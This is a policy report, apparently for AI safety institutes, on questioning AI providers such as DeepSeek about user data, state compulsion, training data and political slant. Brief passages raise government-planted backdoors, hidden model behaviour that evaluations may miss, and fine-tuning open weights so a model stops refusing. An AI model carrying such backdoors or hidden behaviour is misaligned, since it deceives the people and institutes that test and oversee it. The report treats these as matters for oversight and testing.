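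Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but DeepSeek did not. In December 2024, however, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones, sometimes word for word. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them.

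Singer found that the Chinese text had more on data security and also covered open-source releases, while the Seoul text put more weight on red lines. An institute writing to DeepSeek should quote the Chinese commitments, because the company would find it hard to object to a question about a promise it made at home with its government's backing.

| Subject | EU Documentation Form | EU Model Report | Hiroshima reports | Seoul commitments |
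|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, amount, selection, filtering | Short description | Protection of personal data and copyright | Nothing |
| Training | Stages, design choices, computing power, base model | Method, and differences from the provider's other models | Little | Nothing |
| Capabilities | Types of input and output only | Full evaluation results, with samples | How the company assesses risks | Testing against thresholds for severe risk |
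| Safeguards | Acceptable use policy only | All measures and their limitations | General description | What the company will do at each threshold |
| Security | A means of identifying the genuine model | Expected attackers and defences | General description | Protection of unreleased weights |
| Incidents | Nothing | Separate reports, due in 2 to 15 days | How the company handles them | Encouraging outsiders to report flaws |
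| Who sees the answers | Authorities on request; a shorter version for businesses building on the model | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Everyone | The public, with sensitive details for trusted parties |

None of the four sets has a question about where users' prompts go or which government can demand them, partly because the EU has a separate law on personal data. The Model Report covers whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision to release a model, but not whether they influenced the model's answers. The missing subjects are the ones that worry governments most about foreign models, so an institute will have to write some questions of its own and then decide whether to send them to every provider.

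### The case for asking everyone the same questions

In August 2025, seven Republican members of the US Senate (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's R1. They asked about data flowing to servers in China or to the Chinese military, and about harm to Americans from applications built on the models. They also asked whether the developers had improperly obtained restricted chips or broken American models' terms of use.

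Some of these questions are worth asking any provider, since plenty of companies might send users' data abroad or train on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms. If an institute asks only Chinese companies, it can't compare their answers with those of other providers. The senators' focus on nationality also blurred the distinction between R1's weights and DeepSeek's own app and programming interface. The question about servers in China mostly concerns the app and interface.

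Equal treatment also makes an institute more credible. DeepSeek is more likely to answer questions that OpenAI has also received than questions that look like an accusation. The British institute's mandate to test models from anywhere helps its credibility. The American centre is in a weaker position because it must also protect American technology from foreign regulation.

Trade law gives governments another reason for caution, though not a very strong one. Members of the World Trade Organization, including China, have agreed not to treat one member's service suppliers worse than another's. A letter that a company can ignore would hardly breach this rule, but a questionnaire used to decide who may sell to the public might. But the agreement has exceptions for security and privacy, the rule doesn't cover what governments buy for their own use, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to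 hear cases since 2019. An institute should ask a trade lawyer before making answers to harder questions a condition of market access, but it doesn't need to for ordinary correspondence.

Many of the risks don't depend on the developer's nationality. A model that can write working cyberattacks is dangerous whoever trained it, and a successful jailbreak harms the same people whether the model is French or Chinese.

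### Laws that make a provider cooperate with its government

The best argument for asking some providers more questions is that their governments can force them to cooperate in secret. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that DeepSeek's terms put the service under Chinese law. The authorities could therefore obtain users' data from its servers in China without the legal process that a country with the rule of law would require.

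The article called for the United States to ban DeepSeek but gave no confirmed case of Chinese agents reading users' prompts. The senators' letter cited American officials who alleged that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Even without proof, the legal position is a good reason to ask. A British user whose prompts reached a Chinese intelligence agency would probably never find out, and would have no independent court in China to complain to.

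But American law also compels disclosure. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, companies subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or order, wherever they store it. Storing the data in Britain or Germany therefore doesn't by itself keep it from American investigators.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is closer to the Chinese law in its secrecy. It lets the US government order communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the programme's general rules each year, but the government does not need a warrant for each target. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that the government can order to help, and that range probably includes chatbot providers. The 2024 renewal ran only to April 2026, so an institute should check what is in force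 before it writes to anyone.

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance under section 702 and partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. The United States has since set up a body to review complaints from Europe, including Britain.

The two systems still differ considerably in how far a company can contest an order. Microsoft publicly fought a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland for more than four years, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress made it moot by passing the CLOUD Act. DeepSeek seems very unlikely to sue the Ministry of State Security. The difference is smaller for a user in Leeds or Osaka than for an American, though, because section 702 is aimed specifically at foreigners abroad.

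Britain has such powers too. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can secretly order a company to maintain a way into its systems. They reportedly gave Apple such an order in early 2025, and Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users. A Korean official would have good reason to put the compulsion question to Google DeepMind in London.

If the law forbids a provider to reveal government orders for user data, an institute will learn more by asking what data the provider could hand over if ordered to tomorrow than by asking whether it has ever received an order. A provider bound by such a law would deny receiving orders whether or not it had. Asking what it could hand over shows how much data is exposed, since a provider that deletes prompts within minutes has little past material to give anyone. Testers or auditors can also check at least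 some of the answer.

Supporters of extra scrutiny also point to scarce staff. The American centre can't investigate every model equally on its small budget, so it might as well start where it expects trouble. That argument is reasonable for deciding which models to test first, but less persuasive for questionnaires, because sending the same questions to another company takes little work. Reading and checking the answers takes longer, but an institute can do that in order of urgency.

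### What the House committee chairs recommended

US policymakers have been moving towards classifying AI models by country of origin. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their staff spent seven months on it, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

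The report's 12 recommendations would ban federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese-developed models in government systems and contract work, require critical infrastructure operators to remove them from sensitive functions, and bar anyone from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies' systems. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a systematic evaluation of Chinese models, an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components of an AI product.

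The bill of materials is the idea most worth copying abroad, because it works wherever the components come from. The committees' evidence shows why such a list is needed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them, so an official could not discover this use by looking for contracts or invoices.

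The committees accepted that running the models on American computers substantially reduces the risk that users' data will go directly to China. So the case for keeping such models out of federal systems must depend mainly on other dangers. The report mentions behaviour that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and a Chinese strategy of making the rest of the world dependent on its models.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the part of the committees' report about undetected behaviour rather vague, since any AI system might have flaws that are hard to find. Uren has a point about the published text, but the report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published. Organisations should allow for hard-to-find flaws wherever a model comes from. DoorDash told the committees that it does this by treating a model's inputs, outputs and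 proposed actions as untrusted, and by checking that nobody has tampered with the files.

Dependence on foreign models is a more serious worry. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argued that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over other countries even if Beijing takes no specific action. Governments outside the United States could make a similar argument about American closed models. Open weights offer some protection, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer's government decides.

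Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim would be to discourage use of these models without formally restricting it, seemingly by embarrassing the companies that use them. A rule that covered every model would not embarrass any company in particular, but it would tell customers more.

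### A common core, with supplements that depend on the facts

An institute can ask some providers more questions than others without sorting them by nationality. The design below is an illustration and does not describe any institute's current practice.

Every provider gets the same core questions, in the same words. These could be the EU's Documentation Form plus the parts of the Model Report on evaluations, safeguards, security and incidents. Most of the big Western companies have already promised to prepare these answers for the EU. A Chinese company that has made no such promise would have more to write, but it would see the same questions its American competitors had received.

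Three facts about how people get and use the model then decide who receives extra questions.

| Fact | Extra questions | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to computers outside the user's control | Which companies receive them, in which countries, and how long do they keep them? | Whoever runs the computers |
| A foreign state can compel a company that holds the prompts or controls the model | What could the company hand over, change or switch off if ordered to? Could it tell the customer or go to court? | That company |
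| The weights are public | What did the developer find when it tested the model with its safeguards removed? How will it warn people who have downloaded a version with a serious flaw? | The developer |

The questions about compulsion will go to nearly every foreign provider, since nearly every state can compel its companies somehow. They are still useful because the answers can lead an institute to very different conclusions about each provider. OpenAI can name a court in which it could contest an order, while DeepSeek probably can't name one that would rule against the security services, so DeepSeek would look worse because of its answer.

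A company can also evade a test based on nationality more easily than one based on facts about its operations. It can move its headquarters to Singapore in a few months while its engineers, and perhaps its servers, stay in Shenzhen. The move would barely change its answer if the institute asked where the people with access to the system work.

The third fact is that a model can harm people who never chose to use it. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on buying Chinese models would not have protected the banks, because the attack did not depend on whether they used DeepSeek themselves. The Korean institute would have the same reason to question an American company that published the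 weights of an equally capable model.

The design's weakness is that it relies on the institute getting the facts right, when the provider may be the only one who knows some of them. An app's privacy policy might name one country while its traffic goes to another. The institute can monitor the traffic to see where data first goes, but it can't see where the company copies that data afterwards. When a fact remains unclear, the institute should send the extra questions anyway.

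### Three examples

Suppose first that a British official uses the DeepSeek app. All three supplements apply, because DeepSeek receives the prompts, Chinese law can compel it to share them, and it publishes the weights of its main models. The institute should also ask whether the app runs exactly the same model as the published download. If it doesn't, tests of the download may not hold for the app.

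If DeepSeek doesn't reply, the institute can still partly answer the question about compulsion by reading the Chinese statute and the company's terms of service. But it may never learn how long DeepSeek keeps prompts. That uncertainty would be reason enough for a government department to keep official documents out of the app.

Now suppose the official's department downloads the DeepSeek weights and runs them on its own isolated servers. The prompts stay on those servers, so questions about their storage go to the department's own IT staff. DeepSeek still gets the core questions and the ones about public weights.

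One question about compulsion also remains, which is whether a government made the company change the model before publishing it, for instance by training it to avoid certain subjects or by planting a backdoor. DeepSeek might not be free to admit this, so the institute would have to rely mostly on testing. But no foreign state could use DeepSeek to read the department's prompts or to switch the model off. If the department rents the computers from an American cloud company instead, the institute should also ask that company about compulsion under American law.

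The third case is a British ministry that uses a closed American model through its provider's service. For prompts, this is closer to the DeepSeek app than to the self-hosted DeepSeek model, because they go to a foreign company that a foreign government can order to hand them over, possibly in secret. The provider's answers should be much more reassuring, because the United States is an ally and the provider can contest an order in court, but somebody in the ministry ought to have read them.

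The provider may offer to store the data in Britain. That reduces some risks, but the CLOUD Act still applies, so the ministry should ask whether the provider needs to store prompts at all. If it deletes them immediately, an order for past prompts would produce nothing, although a surveillance order might make it collect future ones.

The questions about public weights don't apply to a closed model, but the ministry can't keep a copy of one, so it should ask what would happen if Washington told the company to stop serving the ministry. Such a cutoff is plausible even between allies. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The ministry should get the company's answer in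 writing before it signs a contract, while the prospect of the deal gives it leverage.

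## Asking about data

A provider asked about "its data" could reasonably answer the wrong question, because the phrase covers both what people type into a service now and what the company used to train the model, perhaps a year earlier. With the DeepSeek app, for example, one concern is who can read what an official types into it. Another is whose books, web pages and personal details DeepSeek used to train the model.

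Training data and user data overlap when a company trains its next model on users' prompts. Privacy law also covers parts of both, so regulators tend to ask about them in the same letter. A questionnaire should still separate them, because different people know the answers and different evidence can confirm them.

### Questions about users' data

Six questions cover most of what a government needs to know about the data people send to a service. A company can answer all of them vaguely, so it helps to say what detail each answer needs.

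| Question | An answer that someone can check |
|---|---|
| What does the service collect? | Every item the app sends, including device details and uploaded files |
| Where does the company store it? | Countries, data centres and server addresses |
| Who can obtain it? | The teams and companies with access, where they work, and whether a government could compel them |
| How long does the company keep it? | A period for each kind of data, including deleted chats and backups, with any exceptions |
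| Does it train later models? | The default for each type of account, and how the company excludes people who opt out |
| Which subcontractors receive it? | Names, locations, and exactly what each one gets |

The most useful document to request is a data-flow diagram, which shows each kind of data, the systems it passes through, and the company and country responsible for each system. Testers can then install the app on a phone they control, record its traffic and compare that traffic with the diagram. If the phone contacts a company that isn't on the diagram, they can ask the provider why. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, DeepSeek left South Korea's app stores in February 2025 after investigators noticed the app silently contacting servers of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

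Traffic from a phone shows only where the data goes first, so institutes will have to take the company's word for some answers, and those answers can stay wrong for a long time. TikTok told an Irish inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*. TikTok had discovered the problem that February, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, which also announces a second inquiry. The first inquiry ended in the €530 million fine and an order to stop the transfers. By June 2026, the regulator was reconsidering that order after a court ruling (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)).

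Institutes should ask a named executive for a dated answer to their questions about data, and for a promise to correct it promptly if it turns out to be false.

Deletion is also hard to check from outside, but testers in Europe have a simple way to try. They can open an account, enter an invented sentence, delete the chat, wait out the stated deletion period and then use their legal right to request a copy of their data. If the copy includes the sentence, the company's answer about deletion was wrong. If it doesn't, the sentence could still exist in a backup or with a subcontractor.

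### Italy's questions and DeepSeek's reply

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot. It asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model and, if they had scraped personal data from websites, how they informed the people concerned, including those who had never used the service. The companies had 20 days to reply, according to the Garante's press release *IA* (2025).

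DeepSeek answered the Garante within one day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, records DeepSeek's claims that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, had removed its app from Italian stores, and was not subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but people who had already registered could still use the service. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante rejected the argument and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

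The order lists several breaches. DeepSeek did not explain the main things it did with data, published its privacy policy only in English, did not give a precise legal basis for each use, stored data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU. The order makes no finding on the training data, which DeepSeek had not explained.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a review of the regulatory cases, reports that the ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek did eventually deal with another Italian authority, the competition regulator, which closed a case about the chatbot's false statements after DeepSeek made binding commitments (Newsmax, *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek*, 2026).

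On the day DeepSeek replied to the Garante, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password (also reported in Fortune, 2025). None of the Garante's questions would have uncovered it. Wiz's researchers found it within minutes of examining DeepSeek's systems from the public internet. The database held more than a million log entries, some dating from 6 January, with users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it promptly once Wiz told the company.

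Truthful answers about where the data was stored ("in China") and which staff had access would not have revealed this. Institutes should also ask for the results of the latest outside security test and what the company fixed afterwards. Institute staff shouldn't copy Wiz's search without legal advice, because probing a company's computers without permission can be a crime.

### South Korea's findings and the changes DeepSeek made

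South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) had much more success with the same company. On 31 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek's head office who was responsible for personal data, what the company collected and why, how it used and stored the data, and whether it shared any. It also began its own technical analysis with specialist institutions, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February, a month after launching in South Korea.

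On 24 April, the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking or telling the users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One of the Chinese companies, ByteDance's cloud services affiliate Volcano Engine, had received the content of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The PIPC replied that neither purpose required the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

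The commission estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users. That figure appears to be 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count regular users many times, so the true number was probably much lower.

DeepSeek had also trained its models on users' prompts without letting them opt out. It added an opt-out on 17 March, during the inspection. Its privacy policy had mentioned collecting users' typing patterns and rhythms, but the company told investigators that it had never done so and had written the clause while still designing the service (Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025)). A privacy policy can thus overstate or understate what a company collects, so institutes should ask providers directly rather than rely on it.

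The PIPC told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, find a proper legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its policy in Korean. It also recommended better protection for children and a permanent local representative, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek's Privacy Practices* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April.

Accounts differ on how fully DeepSeek accepted the recommendations. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted them, which made them binding and gave it 60 days to report back, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described the acceptance as partial. The commission planned at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* says the commission reported on the case again in November, during the final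 of a competition for good public administration. The instruction to destroy the prompts is probably the hardest to verify, since Volcano's copies were on its own computers.

To explain why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul but denied everything in Rome, Christakis and Raj point to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, commercial incentives, and how each system holds companies to account. The order of events may also have mattered. The PIPC kept asking questions while downloads were suspended, whereas the Garante imposed its ban two days after its first letter. The ban was legally sound and may have protected Italian users, but it gave DeepSeek less reason to keep answering.

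### Germany, Greece and Ireland

Greece's regulator eventually focused on whether DeepSeek had a representative in the EU. It issued an interim ruling on 21 May 2025, DeepSeek named a firm in Vienna a week later, and the regulator closed the case the next day, according to Christakis and Raj and Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*. A reluctant company can settle a narrow request like this with little effort. Ireland's regulator asked DeepSeek on 29 January 2025 how it handled Irish users' data, but a year later there was still no public sign of the outcome.

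The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information accused DeepSeek of unlawfully transferring data to China, having seen no convincing evidence that the data was as well protected there as in the EU (*Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). The commissioner tried to get the DeepSeek app removed in Germany, but Apple and Google kept it in their stores.

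Christakis and Raj doubt that data transfer was the right charge against DeepSeek. EU guidelines treat data as "transferred" when one organisation sends it to another abroad, but not when a foreign company collects it directly from a user. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other duties, including those on security. The distinction affects how to word a questionnaire. A Chinese company that collects data directly from European users could honestly say that it does not transfer their data to China. It is safer to ask which computers receive the data and where they are.

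### Questions about training data

The questions here should start with sources. A provider could list its largest sources of each kind, with rough quantities: existing public datasets, its own web crawling, licensed material, users' data, text written by paid workers, and text generated by models. (That last source raises further questions about how the provider trained the model.)

The institute can then ask what personal data the collection contained and how the provider removed it. For copyrighted works, it should ask which licence or legal exception the provider relied on, and whether its crawler skipped websites that had opted out.

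The most important question for an institute's own work is what dangerous material the provider filtered out of the training data, such as detailed papers on making viruses more infectious. This matters especially for open-weight models, because users can often train a model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it knowledge it never had is harder. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK institute trained models on data with much of the material on dangerous biology removed. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, although they could still use it when someone supplied it in a prompt. The provider should name the subjects it filtered, explain how it found the documents and say how many it removed, rather than just say that it filters harmful content.

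Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gives DeepSeek 4 out of 15 points for disclosing how it acquires and processes data. DeepSeek earned the points for describing its model-generated data and its general filtering. It got no points for data sources because it did not identify its main public datasets or the companies that license data to it. Someone asked on GitHub, the site where DeepSeek publishes its code, for the name of its web crawler and received no reply.

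DeepSeek said that it trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books. It didn't say which e-books or how it obtained them, which a copyright holder would want to know. The index includes sample answers that would earn full marks. One names only two public sources, The Pile and Common Crawl, so a good answer can be short.

DeepSeek says it excludes sensitive information from its training sources and tries to remove any that gets through. But Christakis and Raj found that its December 2025 privacy policy allows it to collect "Public Personal Data" online to train its models. These statements could both be true if the filters work well. DeepSeek could show whether they do by reporting how much personal data remained in a random sample after filtering.

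DeepSeek's published list of filtered content covers hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement. Research on pathogens or chemical weapons isn't on the list, unless DeepSeek counts it as violence, so an institute should ask whether DeepSeek filters it.

The number of training tokens also helps with the legal questions, because an institute can use it to estimate training compute. DeepSeek reported training the base model of DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk.

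### How OpenAI compares

Nam Seok, who led the Korean investigation, said that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek did so without telling users or getting their permission. The commission also said that DeepSeek, unlike its competitors, did not let users opt out of having their data used for training.

OpenAI's published terms in 2025 covered most of the user-data questions. OpenAI could train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opted out, but did not train on business customers' data by default. It said it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and it published a list of subcontractors. But in May 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stood for more than four months. A British ministry relying on the 30-day figure would have needed to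 know about the order.

DeepSeek faced questions that its American competitors had already had to answer. In March 2023 a fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and the Garante blocked the service soon afterwards. The service returned within weeks, after OpenAI added privacy notices and an opt-out. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed, as Christakis and Raj recount. South Korea had also inspected six major AI services in 2024, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, over about five months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

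The gap is much smaller on training data. OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5 described the model's data sources in one sentence, as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It mentioned filters for personal information and harmful content but not the amount of data, which DeepSeek had reported for its base model.

Regulators have also questioned other American companies about training. Ireland's privacy regulator has been investigating the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. An institute would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's answers on user data, but it couldn't say with much confidence which company had been more careful about its training data.

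### What self-hosting settles

A government department that hosts DeepSeek's model itself can answer most of the user-data questions, since it decides what to log, how long to keep the logs and who may read them. DeepSeek can't train on the prompts or pass them to Volcano. Ko Hak-soo, who chaired the PIPC during the DeepSeek case, said companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged" as long as the authorities watched for security problems (Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply*).

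The department still has to check what data leaves its network. The software around the model may send usage statistics to its maker, and a web-search tool will send queries to a search company. But the department controls the network, so it can inspect all the traffic and block whatever it doesn't want.

Running a downloaded model on a department's own servers doesn't change the books, web pages and personal details it was trained on, and the department can't find the list of sources by examining the weights. Self-hosting may even make questions about the training data more pressing, because in December 2024 the EU's privacy regulators jointly advised organisations that deploy someone else's model to check, to an appropriate degree, whether the developer had trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. A department can't check this very well if the developer won't name its sources.

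### Why privacy regulators ask, and how institutes can use the answers

Privacy regulators have asked most of these questions because the law requires companies to answer them. Under the GDPR, they can demand information from a company outside the EU, order it to stop using people's data and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most institutes can rely only on providers' goodwill and have concentrated on what models can do.

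Privacy regulators also examine more than a company's privacy policy. Sweden's regulator told IAPP that it usually examines training methods and data flows (*How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*). Regulators also share information across borders. The EU's regulators widened their ChatGPT task force in February 2025 to cover other AI companies. PIPC (2026) described a call on AI governance among five authorities, including those of South Korea and the United Kingdom.

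Institutes could benefit from this work, but secrecy rules usually stop a regulator from forwarding a company's file. The simplest course is to read the published decisions first. An official who has read the Korean findings can skip asking DeepSeek whether it shares prompts, and ask for evidence that Volcano destroyed the prompts.

As with the EU's forms, the institute can also ask the provider for a copy of its answers, or ask it to let the regulator share them. If the provider refuses, the institute could send the regulator questions to include in the next formal request. The regulator might not be able to share the full reply, but it could perhaps confirm whether the provider had answered and whether the evidence supported the answer.

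In return, institutes can offer privacy regulators the technical help they often need. An institute's staff could record an app's traffic or test whether a model repeats personal details from its training data. The PIPC may soon need more of this help, because in August 2026 South Korea's parliament passed an amendment that allows the use of personal data to develop AI in the public interest, subject to safeguards and the commission's approval (PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026)).

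The institute will have to ask some questions alone, because privacy law protects only personal data. A draft contract for a naval radar might not name anyone, so a privacy regulator might have no grounds to ask who can read it. The regulator would also usually have no grounds to ask whether a developer removed virology papers from its training data.

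## Asking how the model was trained and what was built into it

Training data explains only part of how a model behaves. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The company then trains the model on examples of the answers it wants and rewards the model for producing similar ones. DeepSeek could start from the same web pages as OpenAI and still produce a model that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, because it can train the model to refuse after pretraining.

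| Question about training | What an answer would reveal | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power did it take, on which chips, and where? | Whether the model crosses a legal threshold; which other companies had it on their machines | Only against the provider's other figures |
| What were the stages, and what did each one reward? | Where an odd behaviour probably came from | Partly, if the provider also releases the model as it was after pretraining |
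| Did any stage use the outputs of another company's model? | Whose habits the model may have picked up | Rarely; the other company's logs are the best evidence |
| Which political subjects does the model avoid or answer in a set way, and who chose them? | Deliberate slant, and any government's part in it | The behaviour, yes; the instructions, no |
| Who could change the data or the weights? | Who could have planted something | Only by inspecting the provider's records |
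| How did the provider look for hidden behaviour? | Whether anyone looked, and how hard | Partly, with the weights |

### Computing power, chips and stages

A provider's figure for computing power should at least agree with its other figures. DeepSeek reported that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. If pretraining required the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated from the model's token count, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. An H800's theoretical maximum is three to six times that, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so the figures are plausible. A company could still invent consistent figures, and DeepSeek's leave out the experiments before the final run.

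Questions about chips are more sensitive. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI had used Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand to get around American export controls (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). If that is right, whoever runs the servers may have had access to a Moonshot model, and an institute could write to them too. But Moonshot could hardly confirm the allegation without inviting sanctions. An institute that mainly cares about safety should ask for the total computing power separately, so that a provider that refuses to discuss its chips might still answer.

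Asking about training stages is most useful after testers have found something strange. DeepSeek publishes two versions of V3, one from just after pretraining and the finished one, so testers can compare them. If only the finished version recites Beijing's position on Taiwan, the later training is probably the cause. If both do, the cause may just be the Chinese web pages that DeepSeek collected. The comparison takes some care, because a model fresh from pretraining continues a text instead of answering questions. Providers of closed models rarely share the early version, so an institute would have to ask for it.

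### Political content

Outsiders have measured political slant better than any other built-in behaviour, since it shows up in ordinary answers.

CAISI's test uses "politically sensitive questions", as quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), together with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that an answer might repeat. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those talking points that the model's answers agree with. For example, if a question about Taiwan came with four talking points and the model's answer repeated one, the model would score 25% on that question. CAISI would then average this with the model's scores on the other questions.

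In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The rate depended heavily on the language of the prompt. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 12% for DeepSeek V3.1 in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2 to 3% for the American models, so the gap in English was only two or three percentage points.

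CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since testing V3.1, so Kimi's 26% isn't comparable with V3.1's 12% as a measure of slant. CAISI also ran an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, on the larger set, and it scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

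Institutes should test models in every language that many residents use. A Spanish institute that tested Kimi only in Spanish would have found almost nothing, while someone in Madrid who used it in Chinese was getting quite different answers.

CAISI treats the score as a measure of censorship, which is a slightly awkward fit. Under the published definition, a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square might appear less censored than one that repeats the Chinese government's talking points, because a refusal contains no talking points. Counting refusals separately would solve this.

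A more serious objection is that CAISI looked only for Beijing's talking points. It put the same questions to American models, but it would not have counted answers that repeated Washington's line on, say, drone strikes. The test suits CAISI's mandate and supports the claim that DeepSeek's models lean towards the CCP more than American models do, but it can't show that American models are neutral.

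In 2024 a team led from Ghent University had models from several countries describe thousands of political figures, and scored how favourable each description was. The scores varied with the developer's home region and the language of the prompt, and Western models also differed among themselves. This is good evidence that slant isn't unique to Chinese models, although the study couldn't establish whether any government had asked for it. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) makes a similar comparison between DeepSeek's models and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

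An institute could adapt CAISI's method by listing the talking points of several governments, including its own. For example, South Korea and Japan both claim the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and the Japanese call Takeshima. The Korean institute could score every model against both countries' positions, preferably after a Japanese colleague has checked the list of talking points.

CAISI seems to have stopped evaluating political content. The CAISI (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has no section on political content. Neither report shows whether the newer Chinese models are more or less slanted than the old ones.

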